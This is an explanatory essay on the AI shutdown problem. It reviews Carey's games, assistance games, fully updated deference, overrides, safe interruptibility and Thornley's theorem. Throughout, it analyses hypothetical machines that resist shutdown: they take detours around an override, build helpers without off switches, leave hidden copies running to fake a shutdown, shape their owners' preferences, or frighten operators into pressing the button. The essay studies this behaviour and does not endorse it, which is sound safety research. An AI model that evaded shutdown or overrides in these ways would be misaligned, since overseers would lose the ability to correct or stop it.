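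A heating system might have a reward function that is a straight-line function of the change in temperature. This can represent an owner who wants the house warmer or cooler, but not one who likes it as it is. If the system can both heat and cool, it will always calculate that at least one of these is as good as switching off, or better. Its designers chose a form of reward function that was too simple, which seems a much easier mistake to make than mistyping a sign, and a harder one to spot.

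### Why the earlier theorems don't cover this

Milli and colleagues compared a robot that acts on its own estimate of θ with one that follows every order, and called the average difference in reward the *autonomy advantage*. Their first theorem shows that this advantage is never negative for a robot that uses the mean of its posterior, in a game where each round is independent of the next. The proof is that following every order is one of the policies open to the robot, so the best policy must earn at least as much.

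"At least as much" here refers to an average over the robot's posterior, so it describes what the human receives only if that posterior is correct. When Carey's faulty machine ignores an order to take the safe path, its expected gain is 27 points, the difference between 28 and 1. If θ is 1, the human loses 51. According to Carey, the theorem fails to protect the human because the machine's posterior is wrong and will not converge on the truth.

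Convergence matters because Milli and colleagues also proved that if the robot's estimate settles on the true θ, the robot eventually follows the human's orders when they are right and overrules only the wrong ones. That would excuse a good deal of early disobedience, but in Carey's game even a thousand orders don't bring the estimate to the true θ.

The off-switch game theorem has a similar gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's initial belief about an action's value matches the distribution from which that value is drawn. The faulty machine breaks this assumption because it assigns zero probability to the risky path being bad. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is therefore zero if it expects the human to be perfectly rational and slightly negative if it expects her to make occasional mistakes. Carey's games are consistent with both papers because they describe a machine that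 doesn't meet the papers' conditions.

### A check for model errors, and a bug that passes it

Milli and colleagues warned that the autonomy advantage could easily turn into "rebellion regret", and they simulated robots with the wrong list of features. The standard simulation had ten actions and ten features. A robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and could earn less reward than a robot that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still earned more than the robot that simply followed orders.

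Their remedy was *policy mixing*, which combines a period of strict obedience with a test of the robot's model. The test depends on how the robot estimates θ. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues proved that, if the size of θ is capped and the human errs only at random, such a robot will follow her first order whenever some θ makes that order the best action. A robot that uses its full posterior has no such guarantee, since a strong prior can outweigh one order. So if a maximum-likelihood robot would refuse a first order, no θ in its model makes that order the best action, and the model may well be missing a feature.

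The procedure has three steps:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, the robot obeys every order.
2. For each order, it also calculates what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received.
3. If its answers match the orders nearly every time, it starts to act on its own judgement. Otherwise it goes on obeying for good.

In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing and just as well when none were missing.

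The check would also catch Carey's sign error, the fault that made the button fail, in a repeated version of his first game. If θ is 1, the human orders the safe path ten times. The faulty machine calculates that it would have taken the risky path all ten times, so it fails the check and stays obedient.

Carey responds with a machine that has a different fault. In each round of a repeated game, the human chooses between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. Because of a programming error, the machine's model treats the two as a single action. The machine sees the human perform this action every time, so it predicts her choice with what looks like perfect accuracy and passes the test. From then on it chooses the action itself, and always performs a⁻. The losses grow without limit as the game goes on. If a⁺ is the act of shutting down, the machine will ignore shutdown commands forever.

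A cleaning robot could have this bug if its software records both "pause" and "power off" as "stop", and the robot pauses whenever it decides for itself to stop. During the trial, the owner's orders go straight to the motors, so the power button works each time she tries it. The robot predicts "stop", records "stop" and scores ten out of ten. After the trial, the button only makes it pause. The check misses the bug because it compares the robot's predictions with the robot's own record of the orders, and the bug has corrupted both. The owner could find the bug by pressing the button after the trial and watching what the robot does.

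The check has another weakness, which doesn't depend on a bug. It covers only the orders the human gives during the trial. She will probably have little reason to order an emergency shutdown that early, so a pass is poor evidence that the robot's model could account for one later.

Carey concludes that a system that handles only some kinds of model error remains incorrigible with respect to the rest. This is a reason not to rely on policy mixing as a guarantee. The check is still worth including, because it requires only ten rounds of obedience and catches a class of errors that Milli and colleagues showed to be harmful.

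### Replies from defenders of assistance games

In the framework's defense, its developers never claimed it would survive errors like these. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that an overconfident agent would be difficult to correct. Milli and colleagues advised designers to make robots err on the side of obedience for now. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool. He did not think that designing current systems as solutions to such games would, by itself, meaningfully reduce the existential risk from AI.

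This settles a question of credit, but the designer of a shutdown button still needs a guarantee from somewhere. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, cites Carey's result as a reason reward uncertainty is not a full solution, and suggests experiments with other mechanisms.

Any safety method fails if engineers build it badly enough, but even a fairly unreliable switch helps a lot if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the machine. In Carey's second game, one sign error sends the machine down the risky path and also makes it ignore the order to stop, so the button fails in every case where the human needs it. Suppose she instead had a separate switch that the machine could not avoid and that failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons. The loss of 50 would then occur in 0.5% of cases rather than 5%, and her average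 payoff would rise from −1.05 to 1.2.

A more constructive reply is that designers should give the machine a wider set of possibilities. The simulations with extra features support this, and so does a version of Carey's game in which the faulty machine gives a 1% probability to its sign being wrong. When the human orders the safe path, the probability that the risky path loses 50 rises from 0.5% to 50%, because this is the only possibility under which her order makes sense. The expected value of the risky path falls from about 27 to about −11, and the machine obeys.

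It is hard to know where the machine needs to be uncertain. A programmer who suspected a sign error would check for it, so the dangerous errors are the ones nobody suspected. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that the approximations this would require can have their own errors. Benavoli and colleagues concede a related limitation of their signalling game. It assumes that the human and the robot share a known prior, which they think is unlikely in real applications.

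A wider set of possibilities also makes the machine harder to teach. Hadfield-Menell explained to AXRP that a system that can learn about features its designers left out must consider many more reward functions, so people have to give it more information before it becomes useful. He suggested that the system defer less when its designers are more confident that they have found the relevant features. A self-driving car might rely on its own calculations fairly early, while a system in a less familiar setting should defer in all cases for a long initial period. The advice is sensible, but it moves the judgement from the machine to its designers, who may be "confidently wrong" themselves.

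Designers can sometimes choose assumptions that do less damage when they are false. Milli and colleagues proved that a maximum-likelihood robot acts the same whatever level of random error it attributes to the human, because a wrong level rescales its estimate of θ without changing the ranking of its actions. A robot that uses its full posterior lacks this protection. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan studied a robot that does not know whether a person is deliberately teaching it or just doing her task. They proved that assuming the second, literal interpretation is more robust in any game with a shared payoff. Both results deal with errors about how the human behaves, and neither would help Carey's faulty machine, which prefers the risky path under every θ it can estimate.

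Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that a machine trying to learn about human error and human values at the same time cannot always separate the two from behaviour alone. If the human in Carey's game keeps ordering the safe path, she may be choosing well because the risky path is worth −50 to her. Her orders would fit equally well if she reliably picked the worse of two options and the risky path were worth 54 to her. The machine could not determine which is true from more orders of the same kind. To rule one out, its designers have to build in an assumption about how people choose, and that assumption can be wrong too.

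## Why a machine that can learn more later may refuse shutdown now

Carey's faulty machine ignores the off switch because none of the possibilities it considers would make stopping worthwhile. A machine with a better model may agree that its owner has a good reason to press the switch and still refuse, because it expects to find out what she wants if it stays on. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, makes this objection to relying on uncertainty. A value learner is *fully updated* once it has learned all it can from the available evidence. It then expects to learn nothing more from its owner about what she wants, so it loses its reason to leave decisions to her.

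### When shutting down beats a compromise

A gardening robot has a bare field to landscape. It thinks its owner wants a meadow, an orchard or a pond, with a probability of one third each, and that she knows which. No single design would do well in all three cases, so it matters which one she wants. The robot starts planting a meadow, and its owner runs towards the off switch. The robot concludes that she doesn't want a meadow, which leaves the orchard and the pond at 50% each.

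The robot is a better gardener than she is, so the design she wants is worth 9 points if the robot builds it and 6 if she does. The wrong design is worth 0. A compromise, with trees on one half of the field and water on the other, is worth 4 whichever design she wants. Picking a design at random is worth 4.5 on average. Shutting down is worth 6, because she will then build what she wants, so the robot lets her switch it off.

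Arbital gives the general condition. U₂ and U₃ are the two reward functions that the machine still considers possible, and u is the best outcome it can aim for without knowing which is right. The outcomes that the humans would reach on their own in each case are v₂ and v₃. The machine prefers shutdown if

0.5 × U₂(u) + 0.5 × U₃(u) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

In the garden example, the left side of the condition is 4.5 and the right side is 6. The condition can hold even if the humans are much less capable than the machine, as long as they gain more from knowing what they want than the machine gains from its skill. It fails if hedging works well. Suppose the machine knows only that people want either a universe full of paperclips or a universe full of staples. It could fill half the universe with each and outscore anything that people would plausibly do.

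More possibilities usually make hedging harder. With 100 equally likely designs, a random pick would be worth only 0.09 points, while shutting down would still be worth 6.

### The option of learning first

The robot can also stay out of her reach, find out which design she wants, and then build it. It might ask her or read the gardening books on her shelf. If p is the probability that it reaches the right answer, this option is worth 9p, which is more than 6 when p is above two thirds. So the robot defers if it has no way to learn what she wants, but refuses to shut down if it puts its chance of learning correctly above two thirds.

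The threshold is the human's payoff divided by the machine's, so it falls as machines become more capable. A robot that could make a garden worth 60 points would refuse shutdown if it had more than a 10% chance of learning the right design. A long list of possible designs would no longer prevent this. With 100 designs on the list, picking one at random would be worth 0.6 points on average, but a one-in-five chance of learning the right one would be worth 12.

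These figures assume that the robot has to act on whatever it concludes. Suppose instead that it will know whether it has found the answer, and can still switch off and hand over to her if it hasn't. Then even a 10% chance of success is enough for the original robot to stay on, since 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.3. It will still switch itself off nine times in ten, but later than she ordered.

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They warned in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Good's theorem on free information, which supports waiting for the human's decision in the original game, gives this robot a reason to stay on, because it can't learn while it is off.

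Staying on also gives the robot time to influence what the person wants. Neth mentions the worry that a machine might have an incentive to make a person's preferences easier to satisfy. For example, a robot that is better at making ponds than orchards could spend the week praising ponds so that the person comes to want one.

### Why hiding the answer does not help

A designer might try to remove the option of learning by making the robot believe that it can never find out whether she wants the orchard or the pond. Arbital argues that this would also remove the robot's reason to defer. Shutting down is worth 6 only if she would plant trees when she wants an orchard and dig a hole when she wants a pond, and in that case a robot that watched her first hour of work could tell which she wanted.

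Suppose she would take the same action under either reward function, so her behaviour revealed nothing about which is right. Shutdown could then be worth 6 only if that action were worth 6 under both. But the robot could take the same action itself, and probably do it better, so it would have an option worth at least 6 without shutting down.

The human's behaviour might also be unrelated to the true reward function. In that case, the robot has no reason to think she would do better than it would. Once it runs out of evidence, it will pursue the average of the reward functions it hasn't ruled out, like a fixed goal.

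Waiting to start work until the robot is off and can't watch her may not solve the problem, because the robot then has a reason to look as if it is off. Arbital notes that a machine could leave a hidden copy running elsewhere while its original hardware shuts down, so that people believe the shutdown worked. A copy with access to the garden camera would see the first tree being planted.

### Why a future update affects behaviour today

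The robot may refuse shutdown while it is still unsure and has more to learn, because it compares whole plans. The plan to stay on, ask tomorrow and then build already has value today, which the robot would lose by shutting down now.

A machine that updates correctly can't predict which way the evidence will move it. If it expected to be more confident in the orchard tomorrow, it should already be more confident now. But it can predict that it will become more confident in one design or the other. The robot gives each design a 50% probability today and expects one of them to be close to 100% by tomorrow evening. It won't start planting today because it doesn't know what to plant, but it will protect its ability to plant later.

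Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine will treat its off switch now as it would after seeing all the evidence. If its designers can foresee that it will then want to act without interference, so can the machine. This doesn't require superhuman ability, since someone who puts off selling a painting until after the valuation reasons in the same way.

Whether the machine shuts down depends on how soon it expects to learn. If the owner lost a point for each season of delay and the robot needed four seasons to work out what she wanted, staying on would be worth at most 5, so the robot would shut down.

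Learning also makes a machine less responsive to requests. Thorstad describes his dog dropping something foul when he asks, although it would rather eat it. A value learner can likewise prefer to carry on unless someone asks it to stop, but only while the request gives it new information. A fully updated machine that had already predicted the request would learn nothing from hearing it.

### When the final answer is wrong

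Suppose the owner wants to keep the field open as a football pitch for her children, but the robot's list doesn't include that. The robot asks whether she would prefer an orchard or a pond. She says an orchard, so it plants one.

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) condenses the problem into a similar comic dialogue. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded.) A machine plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, since only they know the colour. It asks them for the colour, they answer "red", and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

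Arbital uses T for the reward function a machine ends up with after seeing all the evidence it can reasonably obtain. If T is far from what people want, the machine has the same reasons to resist shutdown as one that started out with T as a fixed goal. It also has a reason to resist repairs. If a programmer tries to add "football pitch" to the robot's list, the robot will resist because, judged by its current list, the change can only lead it to build the wrong thing.

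Suppose this owner loses 20 points if an orchard replaces the pitch, and let q be the probability that the robot's list omits what she wants. If the robot always finds the right answer when that answer is on the list, she gets 9(1 − q) − 20q points on average if it refuses to shut down, compared with 6 if it obeys. Refusal is better for her only if q is below about 10%. The robot can't take q into account, because it assigns zero probability to anything off the list. And if she still reaches for the switch after answering its questions, the list probably omits what she wants.

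T can differ from human values without leading the machine to resist people. Two reward functions can disagree about mediocre outcomes and still agree about the best one. The machine may also judge that what people would do without it is nearly as good, by its own standard, as what it would do itself, so it would lose more than it gained by resisting them.

### Does a machine that learns correctly need an off switch?

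Defenders of assistance games question whether the robot is wrong to refuse. If its list includes what the owner wants and it learns which item that is, she gets 9 points instead of 6, so she gains from a machine she couldn't switch off. If it wrongly thinks that shutdown would be bad for her, it has made an error of a kind that more capable machines should make less often. On this view, the harm comes from a prior that leaves out the truth, a separate fault that any advocate of the approach would want to avoid. A prior that gives some probability to every reward function a computer program could express would leave nothing out. Such a prior is easy to describe, but calculating with it may be intractable.

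This is a good reply when the machine learns correctly. It is less convincing about errors, because extra capability mainly corrects factual mistakes, not gaps in the prior. For example, the robot could learn everything about football and still never conclude that she wants a pitch, if its prior leaves out that possibility.

Some researchers who take the objection seriously agree that a machine with the right values wouldn't need correcting. But they argue that designers wanted shutdown as a safeguard in case they failed to specify a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence. Uncertainty about the reward function doesn't provide that safeguard, because it makes the machine willing to stop only until the machine has learned enough, even if it is learning the wrong thing.

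Value learning could still be useful for a while under this interpretation. A machine might remain far from fully updated for years, and models of human error might improve quickly enough to keep up with it. That seems a reasonable hope for a temporary measure. But the machine decides whether the remaining learning is worth staying on for, and slow learning will deter it only if the eventual result isn't worth much more than the delay.

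### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Astral Codex Ten also published a short exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Russell said the objection misunderstood the proposal. A machine could become completely certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero, for instance by assuming that people want the universe covered in paperclips of one of three colours. Otherwise it would keep asking permission, observing and acting cautiously. If the prior excluded the true reward function but included one that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

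Russell also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch game covers it. The robot can propose to stay and watch, and the owner can say no, perhaps because it is blocking the drive. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it. His answer covers a robot that would only watch, but the robot in the garden would stay on so that it can act later, and the owner may object to that later action even if she doesn't mind being watched.

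Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that, under any learning rule people can currently state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Russell had compared a rule for learning values to an algorithm for square roots, which is a real improvement on guessing the digits. Yudkowsky accepted that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But people would need to stop the machine only if the rule were imperfect, and a machine whose rule was missing one line wouldn't let anyone add it.

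Alexander didn't take a side, but he thought the main question was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument holds; otherwise, Russell's does. That seems right, and it explains why neither persuaded the other by arguing about the off switch, since they disagree about whether the learning process converges on the right values.

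Russell and Alexander may also mean different things by a small error. Russell's 0.1% measures how much value people lose, while Alexander's measures how far the machine's reward function differs from the human one, a difference he says raises the same problem. A machine's reward function can match its owner's in almost every respect but leave out her children, and the outcome it ranks highest can be one she would hate. Simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that designers can't assume a small error in the function means a small loss.

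### Doubt that survives learning

A machine might know what its owner wants and still doubt its own work. *The Veto Variable* limits its argument about resisting shutdown to machines that treat both their goal and their competence as settled. A robot that is certain its owner wants an orchard might still keep its off switch working, in case it is planting the trees too close together and she notices first. It then has a reason to defer to her even after it has learned what she wants, but only while it expects her to catch mistakes that its own checks would miss.

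If T is wrong, the robot would need a stronger kind of doubt. It would have to take her run for the switch as a sign that even its final, best-informed answer will be worse than leaving her alone. But a value learner treats any sign of a flaw in its reasoning as more evidence, updates on it, and then relies on the result.

Arbital compares the belief that designers would want the robot to hold with Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be the wrong choice. Similarly, the robot would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its owner's wishes would be wrong, even after allowing for this warning, with shutdown as the only exception. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the traveller's situation, but it is unclear whether any of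 them offers reasoning that designers could adapt for a machine.

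## Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command

So far, the value learner has decided whether to obey a shutdown command, so an error in its estimates could make it disobey. The simplest fix is to add an *override*, a separate component between the value learner and the motors. If the human orders a shutdown, the override shuts the system down, whatever action the value learner has chosen. Otherwise, it passes that action on to the motors.

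Soares and colleagues consider it straightforward to make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. They think it becomes difficult when a machine is capable enough to think of disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building other machines without a button.

### What the override gains

Carey added an override to his button game, where one machine in ten has a sign error and always prefers the risky path. The human can now order the safe path and then, if the machine turns up in the button state anyway, order a shutdown. A sound machine obeys the first order and earns her 1 point. A faulty machine ignores it and heads for the risky payoff, but the override stops it in the button state, for a payoff of 0. Her average is

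0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Without the override, the same two orders would leave her with −1.5, because a faulty machine would ignore them both.

She can do better than 0.9 by using what she knows about θ. If θ is 0, the risky path is worth 2 to her with either machine, so she orders it. If θ is 1, she gives the two orders above. She doesn't need to know which machine she has, or what is wrong with it, to give these orders. Her average is then 1.45, compared with −1.05 for her best orders in the game without an override. The difference of 2.5 comes from avoiding a loss of 50 in 5% of cases.

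A machine with a hard-coded override also obeys mistaken orders. A self-driving car would stop if a toddler pressed the shutdown button, even if the car were right to keep going. Designers must also decide in advance how the machine will stop. Soares and colleagues note that if a machine has begun to construct a building, stopping its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, while taking the building down would keep parts of the machine running for hours or days.

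### A route around the button

Carey then gave the machine a detour that leads to the risky payoff without passing through the button state. The machine can predict that the override will shut it down if she gives the order, but a faulty machine still treats any shutdown order as a mistake. If it assumes that she picks one of the four possible orders at random 1% of the time, it expects a mistaken shutdown 0.25% of the time. Since it values the risky path at 28 and the detour carries no penalty, the button route is worth 0.07 points less than the detour, and the machine takes the detour.

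| | Order the safe path, then shutdown | Best orders |
|---|---|---|
| No override | −1.5 | −1.05 |
| Override | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Override, with a detour | −1.5 | −1.05 |

The detour eliminates the whole gain. The override works perfectly and the machine never disobeys a shutdown command, but it also never enters a state where she could give one.

A sound machine would choose the route through the button state, but the faulty machine, for which the designers added the override, has a reason to avoid it. When she orders the risky path through the button state, the sound machine assigns a probability of about 0.3% to her having slipped when θ is really 1. Taking that path gives her a chance to correct herself, which is worth about 0.17 points on average, while the risk of a mistaken shutdown subtracts only about 0.005 points.

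More generally, suppose a machine expects to earn V points if it carries on, and nothing if it shuts down. If p is the probability that someone will order a shutdown in the button state, and a detour costs c points, the machine takes the detour when

p × V > c

In Carey's game p is tiny, so the faulty machine would stay on the button route if the detour lost it even a tenth of a point. A machine that predicted its owner's behaviour better would give up more to avoid the button. If it had observed her shutting down several similar machines at the same spot, it might estimate p at 50% and sacrifice up to 14 points to stay away, even though it would still classify those shutdowns as mistakes.

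Such detours may not look like resistance. Suppose the gardening robot has a radio override that works within 50 metres of the house. The robot could start planting at the far end of the field, or work at night while its owner is asleep. Hiding the override from the robot would help only until it read its manual or saw another robot stop.

### Helpers without an override

An override controls only one machine's actions, so a machine that can build or program a helper has another way around the button. The calculation is the same as for the detour, except that c is now what the machine loses by building the helper. Carey therefore counts his detour game as violating the 2015 requirements about preventing the button press and about building helpers.

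The machine may leave the override out of a helper it builds, even if it doesn't expect anyone to press the button. Soares and colleagues describe a construction project in which a machine writes the control software for its heavy equipment. Code that stops a crane safely takes time to write and test. If the machine's reward function doesn't reward that work, the machine has a reason to skip it. Likewise, a machine that rewrites its own software has a reason to remove the override if it slows the machine down.

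Designers could add penalties for blocking the button or for building machines without one. Soares and colleagues argue that a penalty encourages a machine to look for loopholes. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to work against the heating coil. This may be too harsh a view of penalties used as one precaution among several, since each makes some workaround less rewarding for the machine. But designers can penalise only the workarounds they have thought of, and a more capable machine will find others.

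### Interruptions that leave no lesson

A machine can also learn from experience to avoid the shutdown button, without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in to keep it dry, and the robot earns 0. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

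Their solution treats the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as an event in the world. Designers specify what counts as an interruption, such as a digitally signed message from the operator, and what the robot does in response, such as stopping all motion. A robot is *safely interruptible* if its choices approach the best choices for a future without interruptions, however often operators have interrupted it in the past.

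Whether a robot has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the value of each action a in each state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that the robot actually takes next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the robot steps outside and the operator interrupts it. Q-learning values the step outside by the best thing the robot could have done next, carrying a box, while Sarsa values it by what actually happened next, the interruption.

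Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, a robot can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 per step on a route through a place where operators may interrupt it, which gives it a reward of 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and the other route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions occur at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay away. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, the modified version updates on an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

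The proofs require the robot to keep exploring every action in every state, so the probability that a press takes effect starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong extended their result, in a weaker form, to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. On the schedule they used for that agent, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, which would be hard to accept in an emergency stop. They left open whether the probability of a press working could rise faster.

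Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two learning systems in a small simulated warehouse. The short path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the robot for the rest of the run. A longer path crosses a button that disables the tile. A system called A2C learned to press the button first. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but the choice of algorithm was not enough by itself. The researchers first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the robot performed instead of the one Rainbow had proposed.

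Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether a system learns about the behaviour it is following (*on-policy*) or about some other behaviour (*off-policy*). Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't predict the result, since one on-policy version of Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies and other methods that try out whole policies and keep whichever earns the most reward do adapt to the override. They can favour policies that hide from supervision, disable an off switch, or avoid triggering the override. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, because an algorithm that ignores every change to its actions fails to learn that it is damaging its own motors.

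### A machine that sees the interruption coming

These results concern what a machine learns from interruptions. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) objects that the results do not cover a machine that foresees its first interruption and realises it must keep running to reach its goal. Such a machine would also have no reason to keep the interruptibility code.

Orseau and Armstrong offered their idealised agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine must resist shutdown. That agent plans ahead, but as though nobody will interrupt it. Carey's machine takes the detour because its plans account for the override.

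Designers might therefore try to make a value learner plan as though the override did not exist. In Carey's game, the faulty machine would then value both routes at 28 and have no reason either to avoid the button or to pass it. If the detour were slightly shorter, the machine would take it to save time, and the human would still lose 50 when θ is 1. The machine would also build helpers without an override whenever that saved effort.

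Planning that ignores interruptions also causes practical problems. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its operators switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should finish or secure its work by then, so it has to plan for the interruption. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Unlike Carey, they also assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, but an emergency button has to work when the reward function is wrong. A Q-learning agent whose reward function contained Carey's sign error would learn to pursue the risky payoff, even if it were regularly interrupted.

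### How much protection remains

An override is still worth having even if a machine can sometimes avoid it. Let r be the probability that a faulty machine finds a detour when θ is 1. The human's best average in Carey's game is 1.45 − 2.5r, which is positive when r is below 58%. This probability may be close to zero for a robot arm bolted to the floor beside a wired stop button, because the arm is in a button state wherever it moves. It could be much higher for software that can copy itself to another computer.

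*The Shutdown Problem* states that a button would be enough as long as it is always operational and within people's control. The override ensures that the machine obeys once the command arrives. But the value learner still chooses where the machine goes and what it builds, and those choices can determine whether the command arrives.

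## Rewarding the machine for shutting down

The faulty machine in Carey's game takes the detour because its expected score is higher if it keeps running than if it stops. Designers could try to make stopping score higher by adding a fixed number of points for shutting down, or by subtracting points when the machine resists.

### How large a bonus has to be

Carey tried giving the machine a large reward for shutting down, although a shutdown is worth nothing to the human. He didn't say how large, but the other rewards in his game determine the minimum. When the faulty machine is unsure of θ, it expects 28 points from carrying on, so only a shutdown reward above 28 will stop it. If it were sure that θ is 1, the reward would have to exceed 54.

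A sound machine never expects more than 2 points from either path, so any bonus that stops the faulty machine also stops the sound one. Each goes to the button state and switches itself off without waiting for an order, which violates the 2015 requirement that a machine have no incentive to press its own button. The human earns 0, the same as if she had left the machine in its box.

| Bonus for shutting down | Sound machine | Faulty machine, unsure of θ | Human's best average |
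|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follows her orders | Takes the risky path | −1.05 |
| 10 | Shuts itself down | Takes the risky path | −2.4 |
| 30 | Shuts itself down | Shuts itself down | 0 |

A bonus of 10 is worse than none, because it switches off the machines that work and leaves the faulty ones running.

These figures hold if the machine treats the bonus as a reward from its designers. If it mistook the bonus for something the human wants, it would reason that she orders a shutdown only when θ is 0. After such an order, a bonus a little above 2 would be enough to make it shut down, but a bonus of that size would still make the sound machine switch itself off.

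Designers might give the bonus only for a shutdown that the human has ordered. The machine then gains nothing by switching itself off, but it has a strong incentive to get the human to order a shutdown. Suppose the bonus is 30 points and ordinary work earns a sound machine at most 2. The machine does better by abandoning its work for any action with more than a 1-in-15 chance of frightening the human into pressing the shutdown button.

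### Why designers cannot choose the figure in advance

The threshold of 28 is specific to one typing error. If the programmer had also typed 520 instead of 52, the faulty machine would calculate an expected score of 262 points. Designers who don't know which error they have made can't know the machine's expected score.

Designers could cap the reward, say at 100 points per step. But a machine that expects to run for 1,000 steps could still expect 100,000 points, and a shutdown bonus above that total would make every correctly working machine switch off at the first opportunity. The bonus is also part of the same faulty reward function, where another sign error would turn it into a penalty for shutting down.

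Training can introduce a different error when designers reward intermediate steps, which they often do because machines learn slowly if only the final result earns points. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens when a reward function treats such a step as valuable in itself. In a version of their example, reaching a goal earns 100 points, but the machine must then wait about 100 time steps before it can try again. The intermediate step is the position just before the goal, which has a true reward of −1 but which the reward function mistakenly gives 5. Under this function, staying in that position earns 5 points per time step, while reaching the goal repeatedly earns an average of about 1. The machine therefore stays there and loses 1 point per time step under the true reward.

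Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching a key. Marklund and colleagues suggest that shutdown could go wrong in the same way. If a robot earned 30 points for shutting down and 1 point each time it reached for the switch, it would earn more by reaching for the switch 31 times and never pressing it. The example is hypothetical, but a designer could easily make this mistake while training a machine to shut down.

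### What counts as resisting

One advantage of a penalty over a bonus is that it can be very large without interfering with a sound machine's work, because a sound machine has no need to resist. In Carey's detour game, a penalty of more than 54 points for taking the detour would keep even the most confident faulty machine on the route through the button state. The override could then stop it, and the human's average would return to 1.45.

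This depends on defining resistance correctly. A narrow definition, such as disabling the off switch, leaves out threatening the operators or copying the program to another server. *The Shutdown Problem* points out that an aversion to tampering must be general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances, and that researchers can't yet confirm either quality in a trained system.

A broad definition would penalise anything that makes a press less likely, including good work. Suppose the owner of the gardening robot presses the button 30% of the time when the planting goes badly and 5% of the time when it goes well. If the penalty is 54 points multiplied by the fall in the probability of a press, the robot loses 13.5 points for planting well, more than the 9 points the right garden is worth.

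A reply in the online discussion of *The Shutdown Problem* accepts that a machine shouldn't keep the probability of shutdown constant in every situation, only where its choice affects nothing else. In those cases, the machine would resist shutdown if it had a preference between its options, but not otherwise. Most real choices also affect other things. For example, a robot that starts planting at the far end of the field changes both the garden and its distance from the override.

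### Thornley's theorem

Bonuses and penalties both aim to change what a machine prefers. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley worked out how those preferences lead to action. His machine can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem makes six assumptions about the machine:

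1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
3. It does not care about tampering with the button as such, only about the results.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between prospects that it likes equally.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
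6. It prefers A to B exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

Under these assumptions, a machine that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and a machine that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause the press. The main step in the proof is the sixth assumption. Preventing a press makes the unpressed outcome more likely, so a machine that prefers this outcome also prefers to prevent the press.

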